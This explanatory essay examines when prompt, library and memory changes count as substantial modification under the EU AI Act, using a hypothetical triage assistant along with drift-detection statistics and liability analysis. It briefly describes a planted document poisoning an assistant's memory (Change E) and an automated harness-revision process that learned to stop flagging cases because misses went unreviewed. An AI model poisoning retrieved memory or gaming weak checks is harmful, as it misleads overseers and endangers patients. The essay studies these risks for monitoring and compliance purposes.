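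The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for a similar incident in February. After the May incident, outsiders could read Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, but xAI didn't make clear whether this was related to the same prompt change.

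According to xAI, an edit to a standing instruction noticeably changed a product for many people at once, including people who had asked about something else. This account comes from the company responsible, and no one has published measurements of how often Grok gave such answers before and after the edit. xAI called the edit a "modification", but that doesn't settle whether it counts as one under the AI Act. The company's review process is more informative because it shows that xAI handled prompts much as it handled code, which fits the view that a system prompt is part of the system.

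Users noticed the change within hours because the answers were obviously out of place. A triage assistant with a stricter prompt, however, would give ratings that look normal. If the hospital keeps monthly figures, it might discover the missed patients only when it checks them.

### Restoring the earlier behaviour

xAI could restore the old prompt because it knew which text had changed. In principle, this works for any change made through context. If the weights are fixed and someone restores exactly the original text, the model behaves as it did before, apart from the usual randomness. Fine-tuning can be just as reversible for a company that has kept a copy of the old weights. The difference is that new weights stay in place if nobody acts, while text has an effect only as long as the software keeps supplying it.

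Deleting one passage from the middle of a conversation is harder. To save time, a language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Chlon and Huang point out that the results for everything after the passage are already partly shaped by it. To remove that influence, the software has to process all the later text again, not just hide the passage.

Recalculating the model's intermediate results doesn't remove what the model has already written. Suppose the triage assistant reads the planted document in Change E and saves a note that a certain kind of chest pain is rarely urgent. The note remains even if the hospital then deletes the document, and it can affect patients for whom the assistant never retrieved the document. To find such notes, the hospital would need a record of which ones the assistant wrote after reading the document.

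Adding a correction is easier than deleting text, but it may work only partly. Laban and Hayashi tried ending each conversation with a message that repeated all the information the user had given. They tested this on four of their six tasks:

| Model | All information at once | Information in pieces | In pieces, then repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

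GPT-4o had lost 33.9 points, and the reminder recovered 17.5, or about half. For GPT-4o mini, it recovered 16.1 of 36.4 points, or 44 percent. The final message contained all the information the models needed, but their earlier mistakes were still in the context. A nurse whose AI assistant has misunderstood a case would probably do better to start a new session and enter the full notes again.

It is less clear how long a shift lasts if nobody corrects it. Geng and colleagues measured positions and actions immediately after the debate or reading, and did not establish whether the shifts fade or grow with further use. Their experiments, like those of Laban and Hayashi, also tested only text that was still in the context. None of them followed a product for months while notes from many users built up, as in Change D. Each stored correction returns whenever the software selects it, so there is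 no reason to expect its influence to fade with time alone, though later notes might contradict or outweigh it.

### Newer models and the triage assistant

The weight-change theorem applies to both current and older transformers because it follows from how their blocks are built. The experimental figures will go out of date sooner. Most of the models behind them date from 2025 or earlier, and the studies that compare prompting with fine-tuning on one model mainly use small open models, which researchers can afford to retrain. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the loss of performance in conversation as a problem for the most advanced models, but the loss may no longer be 39 percent.

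A more capable model may respond more strongly to a new prompt or library, if two research teams have explained their results correctly. Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of their success to recent models' better ability to follow instructions and analyse their own mistakes. Geng and colleagues think two of the open models shifted relatively little after reading because they were worse at learning from long texts. Developers can also train models to resist unwanted instructions, which would have the opposite effect, so a provider can't get a reliable figure for the effect of context from either trend.

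For the triage assistant, the fall from 95 to 88 percent in Change B is smaller than many of the differences in these experiments. A fall of that size is therefore a realistic possibility, but it is not a prediction, because none of the experiments measured a triage system with a stricter prompt. The hospital can measure the change fairly easily by running the same past cases with the old prompt and the new one.

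## Whether a lasting change can be told from ordinary variation

A hospital that runs the same past cases with its old prompt and its new one may get two different scores even if the prompts are equally good, because a language model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much repeated answers vary. With the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at 0.7, all the answers in some tests were different. At zero, the share of distinct answers was as low as 9 percent, but variation didn't disappear. Much of this variation is harmless, since two differently worded answers can give a patient the same rating. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test can also pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system.

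This distinction hardly matters on the input view, because the effect of a text has no legal significance there. The effect view and the range view both require someone to establish that the assistant's behaviour has really shifted.

### How many patients it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the hospital checks 500 urgent patients a month. If the triage assistant's sensitivity, the share of urgent patients it recognises, is still 95 percent, the number it recognises each month will usually vary by chance between about 465 and 485. If its sensitivity has fallen to 93 percent, the average is 465. A monthly count of 465 could therefore occur whether or not sensitivity has fallen.

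To tell them apart, the hospital needs larger samples. A standard formula gives the number of urgent patients, n, in each of two samples, one from before the suspected change and one from after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new sensitivity. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 95 to 93 percent:

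n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Urgent patients in each sample | Time to collect one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | about 8,150 | 16 months |
| 93% | about 2,200 | 4.4 months |
| 90% | about 430 | 26 days |
| 88% | about 245 | 15 days |

The stricter prompt in Change B, which lowers sensitivity to 88 percent, would show up within weeks. The staff corrections in Change D are much harder to detect. On paper, the change can be dated to the 29th correction, which takes the assistant just below a documented limit of 94 percent, but no hospital could identify that date from live monitoring.

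Repeated testing adds another problem. If the hospital runs a test every month at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A company that does this for twelve hospitals should expect about seven false alarms a year from assistants that haven't changed. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.42 percent would bring one hospital's yearly risk of a false alarm back to about 5 percent. But detecting the fall to 93 percent would then take almost 3,900 patients in each sample.

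The hypothetical device plan for new libraries used a simpler trigger: the old library would be restored if the assistant recognised fewer than 460 of 500 urgent patients in a month. An unchanged assistant would fall below that threshold about once in 700 months, and one that recognised 88 percent of urgent patients would do so almost every month. One that recognised 93 percent would do so only about one month in six, so whoever chooses the trigger is also deciding which declines the hospital will tolerate.

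Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, checking 50 scenarios once would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Engineers can reduce this cost with sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and cut the number of runs by 78 percent in Bhardwaj's experiments. They can also compare "fingerprints" of how an agent worked, such as which tools it used. This detected 86 percent of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a fingerprint can change while the ratings stay just as accurate, so it is better evidence of a change than of an effect on compliance.

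Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few runs to decide. The law has no such category. A hospital with an inconclusive result has to keep using the assistant, suspend it or collect more cases, and Article 3(23) doesn't specify which.

### The claim that modification is unmeasurable without a record

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini, Smith and colleagues, argues that nobody can tell lasting drift from ordinary variation unless the provider can record and replay the agent's runtime state, including its choice of tools, its memory and the policies it follows. Without such records, substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design". The paper concludes that a provider without them can't lawfully market a high-risk agent, because it can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

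The first step holds for single outputs but not for rates. If the assistant rates a patient as non-urgent after rating a similar patient as urgent last week, a nurse can't know whether a new note or chance caused the difference. But with 245 urgent patients in each sample, the hospital can usually detect a fall to 88 percent without knowing what the memory contains.

Article 3(23) requires a change to the *system*, but sensitivity can also fall because the patients have changed, as in an outbreak. To tell which has happened, the company needs a record, such as a copy of April's assistant that it can run on June's patients. If that copy does as badly as June's version, the change in patients is probably the cause.

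Replay also makes comparisons cheaper, because both versions can rate the same cases. Suppose the June version misses 3 percent of the urgent cases that the April version recognised, but recognises 1 percent that the April version missed. The net fall is again 2 points, yet about 780 cases, each run with both versions, are enough to detect it with the same power. (Random differences between runs would raise that number.)

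Some changes affect too few cases for a test to detect reliably. If the planted document in Change E affects one urgent patient in 2,000, a test set with 1,600 urgent cases has a 45 percent chance of containing no such patient. A list of last week's additions to the library would be far more useful than another test.

The paper's argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a provider cannot show continued compliance if it can neither measure its agent's behaviour nor reconstruct what changed. A provider with good outcome data but incomplete snapshots is in a better position, and the paper doesn't establish that its product is unlawful. The broader conclusion is harder to accept because the paper reports that there are no validated tests for systems of several agents. Read strictly, it would keep every high-risk system of this kind off the market. The law may require that,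 but the absence of a replay function is not enough to show that it does.

### Rath's simulations of agent drift

The paper cites Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which it calls an empirical study, as evidence that drift is real and measurable. Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several agents worked together on business tasks, so none of the figures comes from a deployed product.

Rath combined twelve measures, such as the consistency of answers and the choice of tools, into an Agent Stability Index, and used the first 20 interactions in each workflow as the baseline. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The drifting systems completed 50.6 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 percent for the stable ones. Workflows with an explicit long-term memory were more stable than those that relied on conversation history, although Change D might lead one to expect the opposite.

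These numbers describe how drift would behave if Rath's assumptions were correct, but they don't measure how often it happens. Some of the results also follow partly from the method. For example, systems with a low index needed more intervention, but the index itself includes how often people have to intervene. A baseline of 20 is also very small. If the triage company used only 20 urgent patients, an assistant with 95 percent sensitivity would miss none of them in 36 percent of such baselines, and its ordinary performance afterwards would look like a decline.

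The limitations Rath lists include the study's focus on financial services, its use of older models and its partly speculative account of causes. The study is more useful as a list of things to monitor than as a forecast.

### Logging and monitoring duties in the Act

The Act already requires some of the records a provider would need. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs that must help identify a substantial modification have to cover the system's whole lifetime. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't explicitly require a triage assistant's log to contain the system prompt, retrieved passages or stored notes, although a log without them would be of little help in identifying a modification made through context.

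After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data so it can "evaluate the continuous compliance" of the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* describes this as scanning continuously for substantial modifications. Article 72's wording is looser, since it requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which would include the ward alarm's reliance on another vendor's risk scores. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

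The hospital holds much of the data. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and providers have the same minimum, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* page. Six months may be too short to detect slow drift. At 500 urgent patients a month, two samples of 2,200 take almost nine months to collect, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose part of the first sample before it had finished the second. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which supports keeping the logs longer, but data protection law may limit how long they can be kept.

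### From a snapshot to a decision

Besides snapshots, comparisons and thresholds, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets Article 3(23). For the triage assistant, these measures could work like this:

1. **Measure ordinary variation.** Before release, the company runs its 4,000 test cases several times and records how much the results differ. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends setting such a baseline for each class of scenario and for the state an agent has accumulated. The company would therefore test an empty memory and a well-filled one separately.
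2. **Take snapshots.** Every week, the software saves the system prompt, the library, the memory, the list of tools, and the version and settings of the model.
3. **Log each rating.** The log identifies the current snapshot and the passages and notes that the software supplied for that patient.
4. **Run the fixed test set.** The company compares each snapshot with the version it originally assessed.
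5. **Apply the threshold.** A result below a limit that the company set in advance triggers a review.
6. **Decide.** A named person determines whether the system changed, whether the first assessment covered the change, and whether compliance or the intended purpose is affected.

Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to investigate, and doesn't make the change a substantial modification by itself.

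Snapshots also help establish when a gradual change became substantial, which the effect view left open. If 200 corrections build up over 26 weeks and sensitivity falls steadily, the company can test the middle snapshot to see whether the change was already substantial, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the week in about five tests. With 1,600 urgent cases, though, each estimate of sensitivity is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. Sensitivity falls by only about 0.27 points a week, so the date could be off by about a month in either direction. That may be good enough to decide whether the hospital should have acted in April or in June.

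A snapshot doesn't guarantee that the assistant will behave the same way again. If another company hosts the model, that company can update it without the triage company's knowledge, and a web search may return different pages. To replay a case, the triage company would have to keep the model's version and settings unchanged and save whatever its tools returned.

### An experiment with a gate for every change

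The steps above find changes after they happen. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested a way of checking each change before it takes effect. The harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, its rules for using tools and the components it combines. In this design, the weights stay fixed and an automated process may revise only the harness. Each revision must pass through a gate, which records its decision in a tamper-evident log before anything changes.

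The experiment simulated compliance checks in a credit business. Each case was an alert about a customer, which the system either flagged or cleared. Partway through, the rule changed. For example, when the ownership share that required a flag was raised, the old harness flagged too many people. The experiment tested three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity, with ten runs of each combination, or 90 in all.

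A revision passed the gate only if, on past cases, it reduced the kind of error that had prompted it by a statistically significant amount and spoiled no more than 0.5 percent of previously correct answers. One rejected revision stopped treating official designations as a reason to flag. It would have removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, but it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong.

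Across the 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed revisions, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a weaker check that accepted any revision with fewer visible errors in recent cases. That check admitted 550 revisions, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 runs the system ended up missing more than 10 percent of the cases it should have flagged.

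The weaker check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones. They could easily see false alarms but not most misses, so the process learned to stop flagging. A triage assistant could have the same problem, because staff quickly notice when it marks a healthy patient as urgent but may not learn for days that it missed a sick one. If they mostly correct false alarms, the memory in Change D could slowly make the assistant less sensitive, even though every correction is right.

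The gate also sometimes treated ordinary variation as damage. The simulation randomly reversed 2 percent of outcomes, and under the most severe structural rule change this noise led the gate to block the correct revision in five of ten runs. When Akhtyamov raised the tolerance from 0.5 to 1 percent, all ten runs recovered and no harmful revision got through. The gate also failed when Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule. It rejected all 8,490 proposals, even though the exactly correct revision was proposed 470 times. The triage company would have the same problem if a new guideline redefined urgency.

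Akhtyamov acknowledges several limits of the experiment. It used only synthetic data, and neither the system nor the process that proposed revisions was a language model. The list of possible components already contained the right answer. The check for harmful revisions was weak because both sets of past cases came from the same source. Akhtyamov didn't test several rule changes at once or effects on protected groups, and no supervisor has reviewed the design.

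If a provider describes the permitted revisions and the rule for admitting them in advance, later revisions are arguably predetermined changes under Article 43(4). This argument is plausible for a fixed list of settings, but much less certain for a language model that writes its own instructions, because the provider would be describing a test and not the changes themselves.

### Changes that an average hides

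Even a precise measurement of overall performance can miss a change within a group of patients. Suppose the triage assistant misses 80 of 1,600 urgent patients both before and after an update, so its sensitivity is 95 percent each time. After the update, however, it misses 33 of the 300 patients over 75, up from 15, and 47 of the other 1,300, down from 65.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe a similar hypothetical case in *Update Opacity*. A provider retrains a stroke triage system after an upgrade to the hospital's scanners. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays inside its assessed range, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know this makes a decision that harms a patient. The provider can show that the system remained compliant and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show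 that the doctor knew about the change.

The proposed threshold for telling users is lower than the one for a new assessment. To apply it, the provider regularly measures several qualities of the system and calculates how far they have moved from the baseline. One simple method is to add up the sizes of the differences. In the triage example, sensitivity falls by 6 points for older patients and rises by about 1.4 for the others, a total of about 7.4. If the threshold were 5, the provider would have to tell users, for instance with a short notice on the triage screen, even though no new assessment was needed.

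Ferrario and Hatherley ran no experiment, and they leave the choice of measures and thresholds, and tests of how to inform users, to future work. The sampling problem would also be worse for these thresholds, because subgroups are smaller. Detecting a fall from 95 to 89 percent takes about 320 urgent patients over 75 in each sample, which this hospital would need more than three months to collect. The company would do better to use its fixed test set to look for such shifts before it releases an update, provided the set includes enough older patients.

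## What each answer would mean for conformity assessment

If the hospital compares its old and new prompts on enough past cases to conclude that it has substantially modified the triage assistant, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even though the hospital does not distribute the assistant to anyone else.

### What a new assessment involves

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider repeats the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which means checking its quality management system, examining the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifying that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. If the triage assistant is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, the provider follows the procedure in device law instead, and a notified body takes part.

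A new assessment also requires new documents. Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke compiled it, the provider must sign an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and keep the declaration and technical documentation for ten years. It must apply the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally, and register most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them into service. A public hospital must register its use of the assistant even if it isn't the provider. If it became the provider, it would presumably have to register the modified assistant too.

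Schnurr describes this as a full new assessment, but the Blue Guide allows the provider to reuse tests and documents for anything the modification doesn't affect. If the hospital has changed only the prompt and left the model's weights fixed, the documentation on how the developer trained the model still applies, and so do the tests of the logging software. The hospital needs new evidence on accuracy, performance across patient groups and resistance to misleading inputs, because a new prompt could change all three.

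Article 43(4) doesn't specify whether the hospital may keep using the modified assistant during the assessment. A careful hospital would test the new prompt on a separate copy first. If it discovers the problem only after the prompt is in use, restoring the old prompt is the quickest way to protect patients, but the legal effect is unclear. A hospital that had become the provider would want to give up that role, and the Act has no procedure for doing so. The hospital's best argument is probably that the assistant with its old prompt is the system the company assessed, so the company never stopped being its provider.

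Collecting evidence from live use can raise the same problem. Software companies often run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. According to Schnurr, an authority could treat such a test either as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, with a testing plan, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this option to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. Consent is hard to get in an emergency department, so running past cases through a copy of the system is usually simpler.

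### Costs and notified bodies

In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) reported a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites a much higher upper estimate of €400,000 for some systems and models. Neither figure is for a re-assessment, which should cost less if the provider can reuse much of the original work.

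Even so, the reported range allows a rough estimate. If twelve hospitals each wrote a different prompt and had to pay the full amount, they would spend about €286,000 to €485,000 in total. If the triage company instead assessed three strictness settings before release, it would pay for one larger assessment, and hospitals that chose among those settings would not need their own.

There seem to be no official figures on how many AI assessments notified bodies can handle. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that countries had been late in setting up their conformity assessment frameworks. Bodies already notified under laws such as the Medical Device Regulation may therefore temporarily assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about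 six months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to products covered by those laws. A broad definition of substantial modification could require these bodies to do many repeat assessments while they are still working on initial ones.

For some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any required third-party assessment. The Office must give the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays. This arrangement excludes AI related to medical devices and other products covered by Annex I.

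### How a deployer becomes the provider

If the triage company substantially modifies its own assistant, it remains the provider and carries out the new assessment. If the hospital makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b), as long as the assistant is still high-risk. The company then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The word "specific" suggests that the company remains the provider of the unmodified assistants at the other eleven hospitals.

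The hospital can pay the company to do the testing, but it apparently can't make the company the legal provider by contract. Under Article 25(1)(a), a company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system becomes the provider, but the parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract. Article 25(1)(b), which covers modifications, has no such exception.

Schnurr discusses changes in purpose as well as performance, and thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed substantial. It is less clear whether growth within a single listed use is substantial. For example, the vendor assessed the tool used by Schnurr's retailer only for entry-level jobs, but the retailer might start using it for every job it advertises. The retailer would add no data or functions, but the tool would affect many more people and may be worse at ranking applicants for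 management jobs.

Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that were not originally high-risk, such as the general-purpose chat system behind Schnurr's recruiting tool. This rule requires only a change of intended purpose, so the company that built the tool with a prompt template becomes its provider under the input, effect and range views.

In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. No one decides to build a recruiting tool, but HR staff use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. They still rank the applicants themselves. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. He describes a similar problem at a university where teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers themselves.

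In the HR case, the Act's exception for preparatory tasks may cover a summary of one CV that a recruiter uses to form their own judgement. A comparison of twenty candidates is closer to an evaluation, and the exception doesn't apply if the comparison amounts to profiling. It may also matter whether the company has adopted the practice. One recruiter's experiment hardly gives the assistant a new intended purpose, but a manager who tells everyone to use a saved comparison prompt comes close to specifying one. Shared memory could blur this distinction, because the assistant might start offering rankings to the whole department after a few recruiters ask for them.

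A low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers, which Schnurr thinks could conflict with the Act's aim of regulating in proportion to risk, but a high one would let a company get something close to an automatic shortlist without a conformity assessment. He finds Article 25(1)(c) even less suitable for an agent that starts ranking candidates on its own during a broader task, because no one deliberately decided to use it for recruitment.

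### What the original provider must share

A hospital that becomes the provider needs information that only the triage company has. Article 25(2) requires the company to cooperate closely with it. As amended, the article lists three forms of help that this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes; and
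- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Before the amended text was final, Schnurr called for guidance on what cooperation should include. The list provides some of that guidance but leaves open practical questions, such as who pays. Trade secrets can also limit cooperation, because Article 25(5) preserves their protection. The triage company might refuse to hand over its 4,000 test cases, since anyone who knew them could write a prompt that did well on those cases alone. The company could instead run the hospital's prompt on the cases itself and share the results.

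The original provider can help only if it knows about the change, but Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a modifier to notify it. He thinks companies that supply a model or chat system to thousands of customers may be unable to monitor every use. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which summarises Schnurr's papers for the think tank, recommends passing information through existing contracts. Companies could publish some of it, exchange some confidentially and give the most sensitive material only to regulators.

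The duty to cooperate doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The supplier of a general chat system can therefore prohibit use for recruitment in its terms and have no duties to the maker of a recruiting tool under Article 25(2). The triage company probably can't use this exception, because its assistant was high-risk from the start.

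The exception can leave a serious gap for the maker of the recruiting tool. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on compliance questions for a hypothetical recruitment system. The system uses other companies' models, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They found that its provider must demonstrate compliance but may be unable to get the necessary technical information, especially about closed models. The bank's recruiters would then find it harder to oversee the system, and applicants would also be affected.

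A supplier covered by the exception may still have some duties. Article 25(4), on written agreements with component suppliers, has no such exception, and Schnurr considers it unclear how the two rules interact. Developers of general-purpose models also have transparency obligations under Article 53, although these may not cover everything needed for a recruitment assessment.

### The five changes under each view

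The table assumes that the hospital made Changes B and C, and that Changes B and D each lowered sensitivity from 95 to 88 percent.

| Change | Input view | Effect view | Range view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long case history | Ordinary use. The company stays the provider, and staff follow its limits on input | Not substantial. The company stays the provider and monitors performance on long notes | Not substantial. The company stays the provider and should have tested notes of realistic length |
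| B: stricter system prompt | Ordinary use. The company stays the provider. The hospital monitors the assistant and reports risks | Substantial, unless the company foresaw it. The hospital becomes the provider and arranges a new assessment | Not substantial if the company tested this setting and declared the result. Otherwise the same as on the effect view |
| C: new library | Ordinary use. The company stays the provider. The hospital ensures that the guidelines suit emergency triage | Depends on tests. If the library affects compliance and the company didn't foresee it, the hospital becomes the provider and arranges a new assessment | Not substantial if the library meets the company's documented conditions. Otherwise the hospital tests it, and becomes the provider if it affects compliance |
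| D: growing memory | Ordinary use. The company stays the provider and limits feedback loops. The hospital monitors the assistant | Substantial once the notes together affect compliance, unless the company planned for this. It is unclear who becomes responsible for the new assessment | Not substantial within limits that the company tested. Beyond them, the same as on the effect view |
| E: planted document | A security failure. The company stays the provider and repairs it | Normally the same. On a literal reading, a successful attack could be substantial | Normally the same. The literal reading causes trouble only if the company never assessed such attacks |

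The three views hardly differ on Change A, and the sensible response to Change E is the same under all of them. They differ most on Change B. Under the input view, nobody has to test the stricter prompt before the hospital starts using it. The hospital can detect the fall through live monitoring after about 245 urgent patients, but by then the assistant will have missed roughly 17 more of them than it would have with the old prompt.

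On the effect view, the hospital can take on a provider's full obligations, including a quality management system and technical documentation, by writing one sentence in a settings field. Few hospitals would want that, so most would probably leave the prompt alone or ask the company to change it. The company could then test the change and remain the provider. This would be slower for hospitals, but the people doing the work would have the test cases and know how to use them.

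The range view can lead to the same arrangement before anyone asks for a change, because the company decides in advance which settings to offer. The company must still show that each setting meets the Act's requirements.

For Change C, the effect and range views would often lead to the same answer if everyone knew all the facts, since both depend on whether the company foresaw the change and whether the change affected compliance. They can lead to different answers when the documentation mentions updates but includes no tests, because the range view requires more evidence of foresight.

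Responsibility is hardest to settle for Change D, because the nurses and the company's software both shaped the notes. If the company designed the memory and hospitals use it as instructed, it seems fairer to leave the company responsible, because the company can limit the memory for every customer, while a nurse can only decide whether to correct a rating.

### The costs of a broad or narrow test

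A broad test could delay repairs. Suppose a fault makes the assistant miss one urgent patient a week at each of twelve hospitals, and the company can fix it by adding a sentence to the system prompt. If the company has to wait eight weeks for a new assessment, the assistant will miss 96 more patients. Yet Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to think its system doesn't comply.

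The company can partly avoid this conflict by disabling the faulty function while it prepares the repair. An authority can also authorise temporary use of some systems before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. But for medical devices and other Section A products, Article 46(7) allows only the exceptions in the product law. A more practical approach would be to treat repairs as substantial only if they create a new risk or make performance worse. Schnurr similarly recommends that the definition generally exclude routine changes.

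The harms of a narrow test are harder to see. With 500 urgent patients a month, the assistant misses 35 more of them under the stricter prompt. If nobody has to assess the prompt, patients are protected only by the monitoring of a hospital that may have introduced it to reduce crowding. Companies could also deliver important changes as prompts and libraries to avoid an assessment. Even at a reported maximum of €40,400, the cost of an assessment is small compared with the harm that several months of missed patients could cause, so cost alone is a poor reason to exclude prompts from the test.

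If the test is whether a company foresaw the change in its first assessment, companies may be tempted to write vague assessments that seem to cover everything. The Commission's draft classification guidelines address a related problem by making providers responsible for describing a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In its guidelines on substantial modification, the Commission could ask providers to describe permitted prompts, libraries and memory just as clearly.

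### Periodic reassessment

If routine updates stay outside the definition, many small changes can add up to a large one. Schnurr proposes periodic reassessment as a safeguard against this, but he doesn't specify an interval or estimate the cost.

The interval matters a good deal. Suppose the corrections in Change D lower sensitivity steadily from 95 to 88 percent over six months, and it then stays there. The hospital still sees 500 urgent patients a month.

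| First check after | Sensitivity by then | Additional urgent patients missed before the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91.5% | about 26 |
| 6 months | 88% | about 105 |
| 12 months | 88% | about 315 |

A yearly check would therefore be too slow for this memory, though it might suit a recruiting tool whose prompt rarely changes. If each of twelve hospitals has its own memory and the company runs 4,000 test cases on each memory per check, quarterly checks require 192,000 test runs a year, compared with 48,000 for yearly checks. The company could reduce the testing by limiting the memory or by checking only after a certain number of new notes.

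Systems certified by a notified body under the AI Act already face a kind of periodic review. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems, and the provider needs a re-assessment to extend it. Providers that use internal control have no certificate to renew, so Schnurr's proposed periodic check would add most for them. But they would presumably carry out that check themselves, and could again miss a problem they overlooked in the first assessment.

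The proposal also depends on whether changing a system's context counts as modifying it. If context is only input, stored notes do not change the system, so there would be no updates to add up.

### Whether product liability law gives the same answers

Conformity assessment is meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays when harm occurs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Hacker and Holweg explain that it applies to death, personal injury, damage to consumer property and the loss of consumer data. A patient harmed by a wrong triage rating could therefore have a claim under it, but an applicant rejected by a biased recruiting tool would have to rely on national law instead, including rules against discrimination.

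Under the directive's own rule on substantial modification, Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. A consultancy that rewrites the triage assistant's prompts and sells the result to clinics fits this description if the change is substantial. It is less certain whether a hospital that modifies an assistant and only keeps using it counts as a manufacturer, even if the hospital has become the provider under the AI Act.

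Article 4(18) of the directive refers first to the relevant product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". Hacker and Holweg consider two candidates, the General Product Safety Regulation and Article 3(23) of the AI Act. The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, treats a change as substantial if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it, it alters the hazard or increases the risk, and the end user didn't make it. They argue that Article 3(23) should take priority because it is the more specific rule for AI, and because using one concept in both the AI Act and the directive would be simpler. In general, a new provider under the AI Act would then also be a new manufacturer under the directive, if it met the directive's other conditions.

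If courts accept this argument, they will face the same dispute about context in liability cases. On the input view, for example, a rewritten prompt could never make the consultancy a manufacturer through substantial modification. The argument works less well for an ordinary consumer chatbot, because part of Article 3(23) refers to requirements that only high-risk systems must meet. The consumer safety test seems easier to apply to such products.

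The two tests would usually give the same result. They could differ on an unforeseen improvement, which the consumer safety test excludes in much the same way as the Blue Guide. They could also differ on a new purpose that adds no danger, such as using the triage assistant to compile anonymous statistics. Either change might be a substantial modification on a literal reading of Article 3(23).

According to Hacker and Holweg, Recital 40 of the directive applies the principles on substantial modification to software updates and to the continuous learning of AI systems. If the assistant's memory counts as learning, the corrections in Change D could be a substantial modification for liability purposes. Article 11(2) prevents a manufacturer from escaping liability for a defect caused by a substantial modification within its control, even one made after the sale. A triage company that runs the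 memory and can limit or reset it would therefore find it hard to blame the nurses. The directive gives a clearer result here than Article 25 of the AI Act.

If the company had planned the learning in advance, the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes might carry over to the directive, in which case the corrections would not be a substantial modification. The company would still be liable as the manufacturer of the assistant it originally sold. But the exemption could leave injured people less time to claim, because Article 17(1)(b) restarts the directive's expiry period after a substantial modification. This gives companies another reason to argue that a change was not substantial.

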